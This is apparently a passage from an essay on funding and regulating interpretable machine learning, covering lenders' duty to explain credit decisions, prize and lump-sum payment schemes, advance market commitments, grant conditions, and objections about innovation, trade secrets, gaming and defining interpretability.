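US lenders have had to give reasons for denying credit since the 1970s, so lending offers some evidence about the long-term effects of requiring explanations. Lenders sometimes change their models because of this requirement, as two data scientists in the GAM Changer trial had done.

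Lenders' duty to give customers reasons for credit decisions seems to have created demand for research on both readable models and ways to explain black boxes, without making readable models the obvious choice. In 2018, about four decades after the duty began, the FICO contest still asked entrants to build a black box and explain it. Lenders might have used many more black boxes without the duty. One way to find out would be to compare banks' lending models with their marketing models, for which they don't owe customers reasons.

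### Paying for a model once

Rudin proposes paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model, which they would release to the public instead of licensing it year after year. She expects such projects to appeal to academics and charitable foundations because the models would benefit the public.

Suppose 100 courts each pay $20,000 a year to license a secret rearrest score, a total of $2 million. A state could offer $1 million to the first team whose readable model matches it, and recover the money in six months. But if building a model costs $500,000 and a team thinks it has a 40% chance of winning, its expected winnings are $400,000, so it won't enter. The prize would have to exceed $1.25 million, which is still less than one year's fees. Alternatively, the state could offer a smaller prize and give several teams small grants to cover part of their costs.

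Paying a developer to invent the model may not be enough. The three rearrest rules already exist and are free, but courts kept buying proprietary scores. Someone still has to install a free model, train staff and check its accuracy as crime and policing change. A funder could pay half on release and the rest over five years, as long as the developer kept the model working. This would give the developer some of the steady income that a secret model provides.

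### Prizes, tax credits and promises to buy

For research on frontier models, the Federation of American Scientists lists grants, prizes and several less familiar options. Tax credits would lower taxes for companies that do interpretability research or organisations that adopt interpretable AI. The credits are simple to claim, but the government would be paying companies such as Anthropic for some work they would have done anyway. Companies would also have a reason to relabel other research as interpretability.

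With an advance market commitment, the government promises to buy a product that meets a specification, if someone invents one. Companies then know they will have a customer, and the government pays nothing if they fail. The specification has to be measurable. For instance, it could require a tool to find at least eight of ten faults that testers have hidden in a model. This measures what the tool can do, so nobody has to judge how interpretable the model is.

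Funding for interpretability research would have to come from Congress. The Federation wanted the White House to name interpretability a "strategic priority" in its national plan for AI research. The budget office could then tell agencies to follow that plan, and agencies such as DARPA and the National Science Foundation would ask Congress for funds. The AI Action Plan supported interpretability, but the Federation warned that the Action Plan would remain "aspirational" without funding, staff and deadlines. It also warned that the government was making deep cuts to budgets and staff at the time. DARPA's AI Forge programme has since turned part of the Action Plan into research.

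### Access and conditions

The Federation also proposes agreements between government agencies, AI companies and interpretability groups. Officials who understand national security threats would attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, and interpretability researchers would then look for the causes inside the model and try to fix them. A company that signed would have to give outsiders access to its model, which a grant to a university can't require. The agreements would need to specify what researchers can publish, or the public might learn little from them.

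Funders can also change research by attaching conditions to grants, without spending more. Few of the conference papers in the audit described earlier formally defined their goal or reported a user study. A funder could require applicants proposing a new explanation method to define what it should achieve and plan to compare it with the simplest alternative. That might be an additive model for credit scoring, or a typed instruction for steering a chatbot.

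A funder with $10 million can support 20 projects at $500,000 each, or 18 if each adds a $50,000 user study. Funding two fewer projects seems reasonable in order to find out whether the other 18 help anyone. Funders should probably exempt some exploratory work from these studies.

### Objections

Many companies would object that these rules discourage innovation. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought the EU more time. Rudin accepts part of this objection. She says that BreezoMeter might never have developed its air-quality model if the company had been forced to make it transparent, and that too broad a mandate could keep companies out of fields where machine learning would benefit society. She would therefore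 limit the mandate to certain high-stakes decisions. The reporting rule threatens innovation less, because it bans nothing and a company with clean data could probably build a decent comparison model in a few weeks.

The proposals also affect trade secrets to different degrees. A reporting rule reveals how accurate a rival method is but nothing about the seller's formula. A mandate could make a secret formula worthless, and a lump sum would reduce the loss only for a developer who received one. In the *Dun & Bradstreet* case, trade secrecy did not excuse the company from explaining its decision, but explaining the principles behind a score may reveal less than publishing the formula.

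The objection that people will game a published model is weak in lending if, as Rudin argues, applicants can raise a well-designed score only by becoming more creditworthy. The objection is much stronger for fraud detection, where criminals could use a published list of warning signs to avoid getting caught. Lawmakers could exempt such uses from any duty to publish a model and still let a regulator inspect it in private.

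Disputes over what counts as interpretable are harder to resolve. A seller could call a model transparent even if it adds up 100 curves. A law could list the permitted kinds of model and limit their size, which would be clear but would soon go out of date. It could instead set a practical test for each use. In lending, for example, a regulator could give loan officers the model and 20 applications, and ask them to work out each score and the main reasons for it. The model would pass if most officers got most answers right. Companies would then have a reason to fund research on what people can follow, and a new kind of model could qualify without a change in the law.
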